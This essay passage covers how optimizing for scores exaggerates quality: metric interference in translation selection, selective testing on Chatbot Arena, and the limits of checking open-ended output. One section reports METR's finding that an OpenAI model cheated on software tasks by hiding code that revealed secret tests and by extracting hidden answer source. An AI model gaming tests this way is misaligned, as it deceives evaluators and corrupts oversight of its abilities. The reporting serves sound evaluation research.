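Developers also use these metrics to choose the output. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates $N$ candidate translations and keeps the one most similar, on average, to all of them. If $u$ is the metric, the choice is

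$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y,y_j)$$

The method uses the other candidates as references in place of the missing human translation. A simpler method scores each candidate with a metric that needs no reference and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Selection of this kind rewards good translations, and it also rewards the metric's mistakes. Suppose the candidates' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric's errors are independent of quality and vary by the same amount. The average gains from keeping the top-scoring candidate are then:

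| Candidates | Gain on the metric | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Only half the apparent gain is real. The translations do get better, but the exaggeration also grows with the number of candidates.

The published evidence is fairly consistent with this. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) cites earlier work in which translations selected this way scored higher on metrics and human evaluators also preferred them. *When is more search useful?* (2026) describes such translations as closer to human preferences than a model's single most probable output.

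*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) documents the exaggeration, which it calls metric interference. In translation from English to Chinese, systems that used a metric to select translations scored higher on that metric, sometimes by more than one COMET point. Scores on word-matching metrics always fell when systems used a neural metric to select. The problem also appeared with language models acting as judges. When either of two judges selected the Chinese-to-English translations, the scores it gave rose, while scores on every specialised translation metric fell.

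*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports that larger candidate pools make this worse, and found the same tendency in summarisation. Both papers mostly compare one metric with another. When metrics disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. For example, scores on word-matching metrics may fall because a better translation uses different words from the reference.

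Selecting translations with several dissimilar metrics is a partial remedy, which *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) recommends based on earlier translation results. In the example, averaging two metrics with independent errors would raise the share of the gain that is real from a half to two thirds. But neural metrics trained on similar human ratings probably share some errors, so the benefit would be smaller. To measure how much a system has really improved, a developer needs annotators who don't know which metric chose the translation.

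### Language models that cheat on the test

A weather model can exploit a score only through its forecast, but a language model that writes and runs programs can also interfere with the test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests generative models on software tasks and estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of over 100 tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a whole day. The time horizon rests on the assumption that a model that passes a task has actually done it.

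In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

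The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

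Each treatment has a bias similar to those in the weather evidence. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but any cheating that METR missed would push the estimate up. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out lets the model's own behaviour determine which tasks remain in the sample. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way. The effect is like evaluating a weather forecast only on days that were easy to forecast.

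METR relied instead on benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

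### Human votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. This resembles the forecasters' panels, which also hid the models' names, but on a much larger scale.

The ranking is valid only if each developer's published score is a fair sample of its results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it examined. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

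The paper then reports a test on the real site, where submitting several versions again produced large gains, even when the versions were identical or nearly so. This can happen even if voters make no mistakes. Each score is partly luck, so keeping the highest of ten tends to select a lucky score, just as choosing the top-scoring translation tends to select one that the metric overrates.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards based on votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than performance on long and consequential tasks. This is plausible, because a confident, well-presented answer can win a vote from someone who can't check it. But the paper's evidence is about unequal access and selective testing, and doesn't measure the effect of style. To measure that, researchers would have to show voters the same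 content written in different ways.

### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

In all five fields, optimizing for a score exposed something the score didn't measure, whether the optimization happened through training, selection or the system's own actions. The gap was very large for TankBind but small for the fastMRI winners, whose scores reflected most of what radiologists wanted. In docking, it shrank once researchers tested for physical validity and developers had a reason to provide it.

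The fields differ mainly in what evaluators can check a model's output against. A weather forecast can be compared with instrument records of the weather that followed, which doesn't depend on the forecast. Docking predictions can be checked in a similar way against crystal structures that laboratories publish after a model has finished training. For photographs and scans, this kind of check is possible only in tests where researchers start with a complete original and degrade it. If a patient has had only a fast scan, there is no complete scan to compare it with.

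A sentence can have many good translations, so a reference translation is one of several acceptable answers. An essay, a piece of advice or a long conversation may have no correct answer to compare it with. Without one, the most useful protections from weather forecasting can't be applied. Nobody can calculate the CRPS of an essay. If a model says its advice is 80% likely to help, nobody can check whether such advice helps in 80% of cases unless someone first defines success and follows up the people who took it.

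People who vote on a leaderboard also get less feedback than duty forecasters, and usually never learn whether the answer they chose was true. Forecasters have biases, but they see within hours whether it rained, and a weather service can show them their record.

The methods carry over almost unchanged to language models when an answer can be compared with a later outcome. Researchers can collect a model's probabilities before an election and score them afterwards, as *ForecastBench* does. They can also check parts of open-ended work, such as whether a program runs on new inputs or whether a cited document exists. This leaves the rest of the work unmeasured, and a developer who trains a model on the checkable parts may improve them at the expense of the rest.
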